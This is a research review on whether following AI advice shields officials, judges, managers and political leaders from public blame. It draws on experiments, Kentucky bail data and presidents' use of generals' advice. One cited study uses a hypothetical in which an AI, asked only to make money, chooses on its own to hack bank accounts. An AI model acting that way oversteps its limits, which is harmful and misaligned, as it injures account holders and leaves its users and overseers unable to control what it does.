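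The German players did not take advantage of the protection. When the agent was an algorithm, 56 per cent delegated, and when it was a person, 46 per cent did, but the group was so small that the difference could be chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made in the puzzles did predict delegation, as did their dislike of risk.

### Does blaming the algorithm spare the official?

Most of the evidence suggests that when the public blames an algorithm, it does not blame the official correspondingly less, as it would have to for AI to work as a scapegoat. Ozer and colleagues' respondents blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less.

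Whether blame appears to shift can depend on how researchers ask about it, because people who have to divide a fixed amount of blame can only give the AI more by giving someone else less. In 2024, Joo studied moral wrongs that involved both an AI and a company. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw the AI as more human-like blamed it more and the humans behind it less. When they rated each party separately, though, blame on the company did not fall.

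Leib and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They asked evaluators to assign responsibility on a single scale, from 0 (the chooser was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). For selfish choices that followed advice, the average was 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI, so evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers. But this did not affect how much they punished the chooser. Leib and colleagues suggest that the single scale may have led people to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between chooser and adviser, whereas the punishment question concerned only the chooser.

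People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that participants who thought it suitable to blame AI systems blamed them as much as they blamed the people involved, while those who thought it unsuitable did not blame them. Participants blamed developers and users heavily for the harm. When an AI gave an openly discriminatory reason for a decision, such as a person's race, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the AI more.

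Even when people rate a person and an AI separately, blame for one can fall as blame for the other rises. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and had them rate the blame of the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's average blame was 86.7 and the AI's was 47.4. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame was 49.7 and the AI's was 73.7. The user was blamed much less in the second version, though the total for the two also fell, from 134 to 123. But the user had also done less wrong in that version, since asking for money is not a crime, so the story can't show how much blame the AI would absorb if the user's behavior stayed the same.

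When another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments included the AI's developer in the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their view of the AI did not change. People may find it easier to shift responsibility from one human to another than from a human to a machine. An experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands gives some support to this. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that respondents held public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. Respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations that had developed the algorithm themselves than to those that got it from outside.

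That second result resembles the finding of *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* that contracting out a service reduces blame on politicians. The company that supplied the software might therefore protect a government from blame more than the software itself does. However, the Dutch study compared two algorithms, so it does not establish that buying one brings less blame than leaving the decision to an official.

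### Why do the results conflict?

Three of the experiments compared following an AI, overriding it and having no advice, so their results can be used in the earlier illustration. The table's last column gives the leader's threshold for overriding, with *q* still at 0.40.

| Source | Whose blame, and how measured | No advice | Followed AI | Overrode AI | Leader overrides if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
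| Ozer and colleagues (first two samples) | Judge, rating | Baseline | 9% of scale higher | 6% of scale higher | About 0.40 |
| Xi and Shroff (brain bleed) | Radiologist, jurors finding against | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% | 0.27 |
| Leib and colleagues | Selfish player, points spent on punishment | 5.41 | 4.33 | 6.03 | 0.29 |

A leader's decision could depend on which of these experiments better predicts how voters react. Given a choice between an AI's option that fails 40 per cent of the time and an alternative that fails 30 per cent of the time, a leader would choose the AI's option if voters reacted like the mock jurors or the evaluators, but the safer alternative if they reacted like the people who assessed the judge.

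The findings do not divide neatly by country. The clearest evidence that AI protects a government from blame comes from China. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens and found that they blamed authorities less for administrative errors when an AI had made or assisted the decision than when a human had. Dutch and American respondents showed no such leniency towards public bodies and judges, but Leib and colleagues found protection among Americans, and Feier and colleagues found some among Germans. Chinese researchers Hu, Li and Wang (2024), in *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制*, a paper on weak moral reactions to AI decisions, describe leniency towards AI as a finding of many psychological studies rather than as something specific to China, and warn that companies could use AI to lighten their moral burden.

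Chinese respondents might also be careful about criticising the government in a survey, but that would lower their ratings for human and AI errors alike, so it would not by itself produce a gap between the two. The country explanation remains a guess until somebody tests the same story in both China and the West.

Whether people delegate to an AI or only take its advice does not explain the mixed results either. Delegating protected people in Feier and colleagues' game, and it protected the user in Carro and Lagnado's story who left the method to the AI. But Leib and colleagues found protection from advice alone, and Tao and colleagues found it both when an AI made the decision and when it only assisted. Alon-Barkat and colleagues conclude that public bodies cannot escape responsibility for discrimination by delegating to AI.

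The kind of harm probably explains more. Leib and colleagues explain their result by arguing that observers punish people for what an act reveals about them. A person who takes the money after someone has urged them to looks less selfish than a person who thought of it alone, and one who takes it after a plea for generosity looks worse. Advice changes what observers believe about the person's motives. Nobody thought the judge wanted a pedestrian to die, so there was no bad motive for the algorithm's advice to excuse. The doubt was about whether the judge had done the job properly, and deferring to an algorithm did not reduce it.

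Something similar may account for the difference between the Chinese and Dutch results. An administrative error can be unintentional, whereas discrimination is a wrong that citizens expect a public body to prevent, whatever tools it uses. The details of the harm also mattered to the Chinese respondents, who blamed the authorities more when they had information about how deserving the victims were. If so, AI advice would give a leader little protection from blame for an honest mistake in a war. It could give more protection against the charge of starting the war for personal or party advantage, since the advice would suggest another motive. No experiment here tested that.

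The radiologist and the judge both made honest mistakes, but only the radiologist clearly drew extra blame for overriding the AI. One possible reason is that the bleed was already visible on the scan. The AI had detected it, which proved that it could be found, and finding it was the radiologist's job. The judge had to rely on a forecast, and an offender's later crime doesn't prove that it was certain, or even likely, at the time of the decision. Leaders receive both kinds of advice. An AI might report that a building is full of civilians, or predict that an enemy will back down if attacked. If this explanation is right, a leader who ignored the report about civilians would, like the radiologist, face more extra blame than one who ignored the forecast about the enemy.

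How researchers measured blame also matters, but the pattern is not consistent. Both experiments in which observers could change someone's pay found some protection from blame, but so did Tao and colleagues' survey, where blaming someone cost respondents nothing. The jurors' verdicts also cost them nothing, yet showed the largest penalty for overriding. Voting is closer to a free rating than to a costly punishment, since a voter gives up no money to punish one candidate instead of another. Only Ozer and colleagues asked directly about votes, and they found no effect of the algorithm.

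The observers also saw different things. Leib and colleagues' evaluators each judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, and they answered questions before each decision to check that they remembered the advice, so it would have been hard to overlook. Ozer and colleagues' respondents each read about a single judge and had nothing to compare the case with. This difference could explain why following advice protected people in the game but not in the courtroom stories. It can't explain the penalty for overriding, because Bernstein's jurors also saw only one version of their case and still punished overriding. Voters usually see only the decision a leader actually made, so they are closer to the people who read about one judge.

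## Do decision-makers use algorithms to share responsibility?

Some decision-makers use algorithms to share responsibility, but experiments have had conflicting results on whether people prefer to share it with an algorithm or a person. Managers relied more on a human expert when they could blame their adviser for a bad forecast, but they did not rely more on an AI. But people facing a moral choice about charity handed it to an AI more often than to another person. Outside the laboratory, judges in Kentucky responded to algorithm-based recommendations as if following them reduced their blame, though nobody measured how much blame they expected.

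Two motives could explain this behaviour. One is to reduce felt responsibility, a person's own sense of having caused an outcome, which can trouble them even if nobody else learns of the decision. The other is to avoid expected public blame, which is what they think others will say or do if the decision fails. Political cover concerns the second motive, but most of the experiments provide more evidence about the first.

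### Managers who could blame their adviser

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) asked managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that makes walking aids. They had to forecast the next year's sales, and an adviser gave them a forecast they could adjust. If their final figure was wrong by more than 10 per cent, an imaginary board would question their competence and ask for a written justification of at least 200 characters.

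The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. The adviser was either a human marketing expert or an AI that specialised in forecasting, and either blamable or unblamable. Managers with a blamable adviser did not have to write a justification if they did not change the adviser's forecast, however wrong it was. Managers with an unblamable adviser had to justify any large error.

Every manager received the same poor forecast. Aschauer and colleagues had calculated it as a weighted average of the previous year's sales and the previous year's forecast, which does not suit sales that grow from year to year. Managers could see the adviser's past errors and correct for them, and they earned slightly more if their own forecast was accurate. Those with an adviser they could blame therefore had to choose between a better forecast and protection from the board.

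| Adviser | Managers | Average adjustment to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, unblamable | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert, blamable | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, unblamable | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers gave an expert's forecast more weight when they could blame the expert. They adjusted it only about half as much as the forecast of an expert they couldn't blame, and their final forecasts were slightly worse. They did not give an AI's forecast more weight when they could blame the AI. General algorithm aversion doesn't explain this, because managers treated the AI and the expert alike when neither could be blamed, and they considered the AI as competent and trustworthy as the expert.

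The result is evidence against the idea that managers use AI as a scapegoat, because the rule protected them equally with either adviser. A manager who only wanted to avoid writing 200 characters could have left the AI's forecast alone. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to accept blame placed on a person more readily than blame placed on software. The study did not measure that expectation and involved no real superior, so the managers may have been following a habit from their own workplaces.

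The evidence is thin, though. Aschauer and colleagues excluded 82 of the 225 managers who took part because they failed questions about the instructions. If the four groups were about equal in size at first, these exclusions removed more people from the blamable groups, which may have made the groups less comparable. The difference between the human and AI results also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). And having to write a short justification is a much weaker threat than losing an election.

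Managers reported feeling less responsible when their adviser, whether human or AI, was blamable. So the blamable AI seems to have reduced their sense of responsibility without leading them to follow its advice more closely.

### Would a conversational system be easier to blame?

Managers who felt comfortable with the idea of interacting with the AI were more willing to share responsibility with it. Aschauer and colleagues treat this comfort as a measure of the AI's social competence, or its ability to deal with people. Among managers with a blamable AI, those who rated its social competence low adjusted its forecast by 6.85 per cent on average, compared with 4.48 per cent for those who rated it high. The latter figure was closer to the 2 or 3 per cent for a blamable human.

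Aschauer and colleagues suggest that an adviser with social skills could help a manager explain a failure to a superior. They speculate that managers would rather share responsibility with a system that speaks than with one that displays a number on a screen. But the pattern behind this idea is statistically weak (*p* = 0.071) and comes from splitting a group of 33 in two. The managers also only read a description of the AI. The experiment compared people with different attitudes to the same imaginary system, so it can't show that giving a system a voice would change anyone's behaviour.

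Conversational systems, which are now common, may make better scapegoats than a forecasting program because a leader can ask one to explain its recommendation and quote the answer later. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's advice also protected people about as well as a human's. But the transcript of a conversation would make the leader look worse if it showed that they pressed the system until it recommended what they wanted, or ignored its warnings.

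Aschauer and colleagues mention that an AI could also become blamable if superiors impose it on the whole company. An officer whose ministry requires a particular system can point to that requirement when the system's advice turns out badly. A head of government can't use that excuse as easily, since the ministry answers to them.

### Handing a moral choice to a machine

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found a preference for AI in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants chose between two donations to well-regarded charities: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, which was the default, or $7 to give vitamin A to seven children. Before choosing, they could delegate the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

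The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, and the researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. 17 per cent of participants delegated to an AI, compared with 6.75 per cent to a person. The second experiment used samples of the German and American populations, about 4,800 people in all, some of whom faced only a hypothetical choice. In this experiment, 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI and 18.3 per cent to a person.

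Nobody was going to hold the participants to account for their choice, so these results concern felt responsibility rather than public blame. Even for felt responsibility, the reasons people gave in the first experiment do not point straightforwardly to a wish to escape it. Among those who delegated to a person, 44 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI. But more people delegated to the AI, so these percentages represent similar numbers of people, 12 and 13 respectively. The groups differed more in how many people expected the delegate to make a better decision, with 30 saying so of the AI and only one of the human. By the participants' own account, the AI was more popular because they thought it would choose better, not because it was better at taking responsibility.

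They had little basis for thinking so, because Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about the AI's quality or training. The AI was a neural network trained on the decisions of participants who had chosen for themselves, so it imitated the kind of choice another participant would have made.

The second experiment tested whether people form a high opinion of AI because it suits them. Participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it an average of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI 2.47 in both cases. Because Hüholt and Szech assigned participants to these groups at random, the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. The researchers infer that people who faced a real decision and could delegate it to an AI came to think better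 of AI to justify doing so.

This is good evidence that such motivated belief exists, but the effect is small, at less than a fifth of a point, and the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. Besides having different stakes, the real version gave people who kept the decision only 20 seconds to make it. But the time limit alone can't explain the result, because it also applied to people who could delegate only to a person, and their opinion of AI didn't change.

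Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify passing a moral decision to another human, who is no better placed to make it than they are. An AI is a different kind of decision-maker with uncertain abilities, so people can tell themselves that it will do better.

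If leaders reason in this way, they may sincerely believe in the recommendation they are using to escape responsibility. Their deference would then be hard to distinguish from automation bias. It would also be harder for an inquiry to expose them, because they would have no private doubts to admit.

Aschauer's managers preferred a human while Hüholt and Szech's participants preferred an AI, perhaps because their situations differed. The human alternative was a marketing expert for the managers but a randomly chosen stranger for the participants. The managers also had to satisfy an imaginary board, while the participants answered only to themselves. An AI may be useful for easing one's own conscience but less useful when someone else demands an explanation. Neither experiment tested this, and they also differed in whether people took advice or delegated the decision. A head of government choosing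 between an AI and a general has an expert available and must answer to others, so the managers' situation is the closer match, although the study of it was much smaller.

### Self-blame after bad advice

The evidence is mixed on whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine than when they share it with a person. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was a quarter of a point larger when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate, so delegating may not have caused the difference. Aschauer and colleagues found no difference between human and AI advisers in how responsible managers felt.

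Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, looked at how people feel after advice turns out to be wrong. Participants imagined going to a shop for a particular phone, buying another model on the advice of either a clerk or an algorithm-based website, and later realising that their original choice would have been better. On average, they rated their responsibility for the choice at 8.4 out of 10 when the advice came from the clerk and 6.6 when it came from the website. In a second scenario, set a year later, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

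Regret, guilt and disappointment didn't differ between the two groups, though one would expect some difference in guilt or regret if the machine had relieved people of a burden. Beretta and colleagues also kept only 38 of their 85 participants after removing those who gave inconsistent answers or took too long. Only the second comparison of responsibility met the usual standard of statistical significance.

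Everyone in the phone story followed the advice, so the story doesn't show how people feel after rejecting good advice. Regret over such a rejection could produce the extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

### Do unpleasant decisions make algorithms more attractive?

If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should want them most when any choice will hurt somebody. Hüholt and Szech tested this in their first experiment by asking half the participants which of two donation vouchers to destroy and the other half which charity should receive a donation. Delegation to the AI was similar in both groups, at 16.2 per cent for destroying a voucher and 17.7 per cent for giving a donation. Delegation to a person was higher for destroying a voucher (9.0 per cent) than for giving a donation (4.5 per cent), though the difference could be due to chance.

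Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tried the same idea with decisions about staff. Between March and May 2018, they asked 288 people in Germany, mainly graduate students and young professionals, to imagine being a senior manager in a large company and predict how well ten software engineers would perform in a new role. Some read that the company would promote those with the highest scores, and others that it would dismiss those with the lowest. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm. Half of the participants first had ten practice rounds that showed the algorithm's predictions beside the engineers' real scores.

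Participants left the predictions to the algorithm in 25 per cent of dismissal cases and 21 per cent of promotion cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm at work in practice rounds had a much larger effect, reducing the share of participants who delegated to it from about 30 per cent to 15 per cent. Its errors discouraged them even though they were no larger than the participants' own. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that algorithm aversion outweighed any wish to avoid blame.

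These two experiments are evidence against a strong general urge to pass unpleasant decisions to a machine. They are weaker evidence about public blame, since the engineers were imaginary and no participant had to face an angry employee or a newspaper. People may also fail to use protection from blame when it exists. In Feier and colleagues' game, players did not anticipate that delegating to an algorithm would bring lighter punishment.

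### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Albright, who studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Judges decided by phone, usually within a few minutes, whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. A court employee described the case and could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court was low, moderate or high. This risk level came from a checklist that scored each defendant from 0 to 24.

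In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail (release without payment) for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. The way risk was calculated didn't change, and judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The law allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from a recommendation based on that level. If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information, the law should have made no difference. If they also make a mistaken release less damaging to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

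The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31 per cent.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those who scored 13 received the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more likely just below the line than just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because defendants above the line were also labeled "high" risk and more often had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

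The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. To account for this, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail rates at that cutoff was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of these gaps implies that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before the law.

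After adjusting for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient bail between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points more likely in marginal cases. Among defendants just above the line, 16 per cent received lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 30 to 40 per cent. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright's estimate of the increase was 50 per cent.

Results for defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors also support the finding. A judge could have learned almost nothing from the label "low" for these defendants, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

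### Did the judges expect to share the blame?

The Kentucky data strongly support the claim that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, but they don't show that judges followed the recommendation because they expected to share the blame. Albright's model compares only two explanations, and the data are inconsistent with the one based on information alone. Judges may instead have treated the law as guidance on how much risk the state was willing to accept, or chosen the option that did not require them to give a reason. Either would have increased lenient bail even if no judge thought about blame.

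Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These cases show that officials use rules to deflect blame and that critics notice when officials ignore an assessment, but they can't show what Kentucky's judges were thinking.

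Albright has described the mechanism more cautiously over time, referring to "reputational cover" in the 2024 version and to lower liability in the 2025 version. In the abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website as of June 2026, Albright writes that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". That wording fits the evidence better because it leaves open what the cost is.

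If the judges were protected from blame, that protection came mainly from the state legislature. The checklist produced a score, but lawmakers decided which scores should lead to lenient bail. They set the threshold so high that 90 per cent of defendants qualified, although judges had been granting lenient bail to only 32 per cent. A judge could therefore point to a decision by elected representatives. A leader who followed a military AI would have nothing comparable unless a law or an official doctrine called for following its advice.

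Even with the legislature's backing, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The recommendation changed many decisions, but most judges did not simply defer to it.

### When elections are close

Elections are a better way to study expected public blame, because they change how closely the public watches a judge while the algorithm stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants on bail changed little, so the extra deference did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

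This evidence comes closest to the position of an elected politician, and it fits the idea that overriding an algorithm feels riskier when voters are paying attention. But a judge who wants to look tough on crime before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. It would be stronger evidence of political cover if judges released more defendants on an algorithm's recommendation before elections, since they would then be relying on the advice to excuse a risk.

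In *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) describe two survey experiments, now under way, that examine the question more directly with municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland. The first examines what officials would give up in the design of an AI system to protect themselves, for example whether they would accept a less fair system if it exposed them to less blame. The second tests whether they see AI as a way to avoid blame. Hemesath and colleagues expect officials to hand authority to AI when a decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash, because an opaque system hides where the decision came from.

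When they outlined the project for a workshop in April 2026, they were still collecting data and had no results. They predict the opposite of what Aschauer and colleagues found, which was that managers facing a threat to their reputation preferred to share responsibility with a human.

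## Do political leaders use their generals' advice as political cover?

American presidents use their generals' advice as political cover. They also choose and shape that advice, so a president who appears to defer may be getting the recommendation he wanted. Generals are the closest precedent for a military AI because they recommend a course of action and an elected leader decides. Research on generals also covers how the public treats a head of government, which the experiments on judges, doctors and managers could not. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, and the main survey experiments date from 2020 or earlier.

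### Support before a war

Opposition from generals reduces public support for a proposed war more than their endorsement increases it. In *Listening to the Generals*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013) surveyed 5,500 Americans online between May and July 2012 to see how senior officers' views affect support for using force abroad. According to CNAS (2013), the think tank that published the results, support fell by 7 percentage points when the military opposed an intervention and rose by 3 when the military backed it. Republicans responded most strongly.

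On these figures, a president gains more by preventing an objection than by winning an endorsement. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found the same imbalance in experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews. Officers' opinions mattered mainly because they made a mission seem more or less legitimate, and less because they changed whether people expected it to succeed.

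Robinson's experiment in *Danger Close* (2018) came closer to the case of a leader who rejects advice. The president and a military figure took opposite sides on a proposed intervention, and the officer challenged the president in one of several ways. The officer's view influenced respondents regardless of their party or the president's, largely because they found officers credible.

In a survey experiment on American military officers, Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public opposition made them less likely to recommend using force. A president who cites a general's independent judgment may therefore be citing advice that public opinion has already influenced.

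None of these experiments measured blame for an intervention that had gone wrong. A president could win public support for a war and still take all the blame for losing it.

### Blame after a failure

*You and Whose Army?* (Kenwick and Maxey 2021) provides the most direct evidence that advice can protect a head of government. American respondents read a statement by a fictional president about a possible counterterrorism raid. The president said he had based his decision on the recommendation of his national security adviser, who was a general in some versions and a civilian in others. Respondents then learned that the United States had stayed out, had carried out the raid, had carried it out and succeeded, or had carried it out and failed.

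The president's approval was higher with a general as adviser in every version except a clear success, when the adviser's background made no difference. After the failed raid, 38.6 per cent of respondents held the president responsible if the adviser was a civilian, compared with 25.8 per cent if the adviser was a general. The share who blamed the adviser was 13.3 per cent for a civilian and 20.4 per cent for a general.

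The other respondents presumably blamed both, since that was the remaining answer. If so, the share who held the president at least partly responsible fell only from about 87 to 80 per cent. The general's role mostly let the president share the blame, and few people excused the president entirely. When the raid succeeded, respondents tended to give a military adviser more credit than the president, so a president who has this protection also tends to give up credit for success.

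The experiment shows that a president receives less blame for a failure after following a general's advice than after following a civilian's. It did not test what happens when a president receives no advice or overrides it. The result also qualifies the idea that cover works best when a leader does not mention it. The president in the experiment named his adviser openly, but he did so before anyone knew the outcome, when it could not yet sound like an excuse.

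Presidents seem to mention generals most when they most need political protection. Kenwick and Maxey examined 798 presidential addresses on military interventions from 1990 to 2013 and found more references to the military in speeches with a negative tone. George W. Bush cited military advice more often as casualties rose early in the 2007 troop increase in Iraq, and less often once the policy appeared to be working. This pattern is consistent with fear of blame, but a president explaining heavy casualties also has more military news to report, and the speeches are not enough to separate the two explanations.

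### President Bush and General Petraeus

During the Iraq War, Bush first followed the advice of a general he had come to disagree with, then appointed one who shared his view. Payne (2023) reconstructed these decisions in *Bargaining with the Military* from declassified documents, memoirs and dozens of interviews with officials and commanders.

In 2006, General George Casey commanded the coalition forces in Iraq. His strategy was to hand security over to Iraqi forces so that American troops could leave, but sectarian violence was growing. At a news conference in July, President Bush said of Casey that "it's his judgment that I rely upon". That spring, Bush had privately told his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, that the strategy was not working. In a 2015 interview, he confirmed that by 12 June 2006 he had concluded that it could not work. Yet he let Casey try twice that summer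 to secure Baghdad on the same assumptions. Bush announced a "surge" of five extra brigades only in January 2007, after his party had lost heavily in the congressional elections.

For about seven months, then, Bush kept to a strategy he believed would fail. The leader in the earlier illustration does much the same, but Bush seems to have feared a different consequence. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, thinks Bush worried that generals would resign in protest or air their objections in Congress. Democratic leaders, who were already calling for troops to leave, could have exploited the split. This would have hurt Bush as soon as he overruled Casey, even if the new strategy later succeeded. McLaughlin and Spiess's fixed penalty for every override therefore fits the case better than extra blame for failed overrides.

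Bush's aides recall other reasons for the delay. Meghan O'Sullivan, who advised him on Iraq, says he wanted to give Casey a chance to prove his strategy. Hadley says the White House wanted the military to ask for a review itself, and its staff sent Casey fifty pointed questions to encourage one. Presidents may also defer because they have nobody else to ask. *Principals with Agency* (2022) found that the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations deferred on the use of special operations forces, where the military had a near monopoly on expertise.

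Bush then replaced Casey with General David Petraeus, whose opinion the White House already knew. When O'Sullivan had asked him how many troops he would want as commander, Petraeus had answered, "Everything you can get your hands on."

By the middle of 2007, Bush and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, wanted to announce a small withdrawal that autumn. They hoped it would show that the surge was working and let them keep a large force in Iraq for longer. According to Gates's memoir, they agreed that the initiative "would have to come from Petraeus". Gates pressed the plan on him in several meetings. Petraeus accepted the reasoning but once told Gates, "You know, I could make your life miserable", which Gates took as a threat.

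The public heard a simpler account in September. The White House's *"Return On Success" Guiding Principle For Troop Levels In Iraq* (2007), a fact sheet for that evening's televised address, said Bush had accepted Petraeus's recommendations after consulting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The White House said the recommendations would bring 5,700 troops home by Christmas and cut the force from 20 combat brigades to 15 by the following July. Two days later, in *The President's Radio Address*, Bush (2007) again presented the reduction as Petraeus's recommendation.

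There is good evidence that Bush wanted a credible general to recommend his policy in public. Pete Mansoor, who served under Petraeus, recalls that the president knew he had lost credibility with Americans and that Petraeus had it. Bush later described his concessions to the Joint Chiefs in December 2006 as a practical step, taken because he feared that dissent would leak and encourage Republicans to fight him over war funding.

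These statements mostly concern support for a policy that was still under way, and do not show that Bush wanted someone to blame if the surge failed. Commentators often assume that politicians have this motive. Brookings' *Which Military Opinions to Listen To*, for example, attributes the undue weight given to officers' opinions partly to politicians who want to "shirk the responsibility for making a decision". Nothing in Payne's account proves this of Bush, though a president would be unlikely to admit wanting to escape blame. Most of the testimony is retrospective and comes from people with reputations to protect. The testimony also does not show how much Petraeus would have recommended without Gates's prompting, though Payne concludes that Petraeus could honestly call the recommendations his own.

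Admiral Michael Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under Bush and Obama, told Payne that consulting commanders helps to "inoculate the president from criticism".

### How would an AI system compare with a general?

The available evidence suggests that a general gives a leader better political cover than an AI system would. An AI would have some advantages, but the case for them is mainly argument rather than evidence.

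A general's clearest advantage over an AI is public prestige. In polls during the Iraq War, an average of 76 per cent of Americans had high confidence in the military, compared with 40 per cent for the presidency. Payne also cites a later survey in which 83 per cent thought that a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice. No experiment described here compares a general's advice with an AI's, so the size of this advantage is unknown. In Ozer and colleagues' courtroom experiment, an algorithm affected blame about as much as a probation officer did, but probation officers have far less prestige than generals. The finding about legitimacy also suggests that generals have an advantage. If officers persuade people mainly by making a mission seem rightful, software that only forecasts success more accurately might not replace them.

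However, a leader can diminish a general's prestige by using it as political cover. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, gave respondents different descriptions of President Trump's decision to deploy troops. They concluded that presidents risk lowering the public's esteem for the military when they use it to cover a partisan effort.

An AI probably also gives worse cover because it is harder to blame by name. A fifth of Kenwick and Maxey's respondents blamed the general for the failed raid, and Aschauer and colleagues' managers preferred to share responsibility with a human. A president can also dismiss a general, which shows the public that somebody has been held responsible for the failure. Switching off a program might look less like accountability, although a leader could cancel the supplier's contract. This evidence is indirect, and an AI may be easier to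 blame in one respect, because it lacks the admirers in Congress and among veterans who will defend a general.

An AI offers a leader better cover than a general in one respect, because a general can dispute the leader's account. Officers can leak, resign or answer questions in Congress, and Payne documents presidents worrying about all three. Professional norms restrain officers to some extent. Fissell (2026), writing on American civil-military law, favours distinguishing advising from advocacy and treating advocacy as the more serious breach of civilian control. An AI will not tell a journalist that the president misrepresented its advice, though the officers who run it might.

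That silence would also make an AI easier to override. Bush apparently stayed with Casey's strategy partly because he feared what the generals would do if he rejected it. A leader who rejects an AI's recommendation has no such fear if nobody learns of it. The evidence that generals' objections constrain presidents is strong, but the point about AI is only inferred from it.

A written record of advice could help a leader who followed it and hurt one who ignored it. In 2011, Mullen sent the White House a memorandum that treated 10,000 troops as the minimum for staying in Iraq, well above what President Obama wanted. Officials were alarmed because a written warning could leak and help Obama's critics. An AI system that logs every exchange would create such a record each time it gave advice. The 2011 episode is evidence that leaders fear written dissent, but it doesn't show whether a log would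 reassure them when the advice is favourable.

Leaders choose their generals too. Obama bypassed Mullen by turning to his deputy, General James Cartwright, who was willing to propose smaller forces. Payne observes that the public barely distinguishes between generals inside and outside the chain of command, so a president has many to choose from. In Kenwick and Maxey's experiment, the general held a post that the president fills and still drew blame away from the president, which is evidence that a hand-picked adviser can provide political cover.

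A leader's staff could choose an AI's supplier, set its priorities, or reword a question until they got the answer they wanted. This would take less time than finding a sympathetic general, and fewer people would notice. An AI might therefore be better cover than a general, as long as the public thought it was neutral. If the rewording became public, it could discredit the advice as thoroughly as Bush's conditions discredited his Social Security commission. No experiment has tested either possibility.

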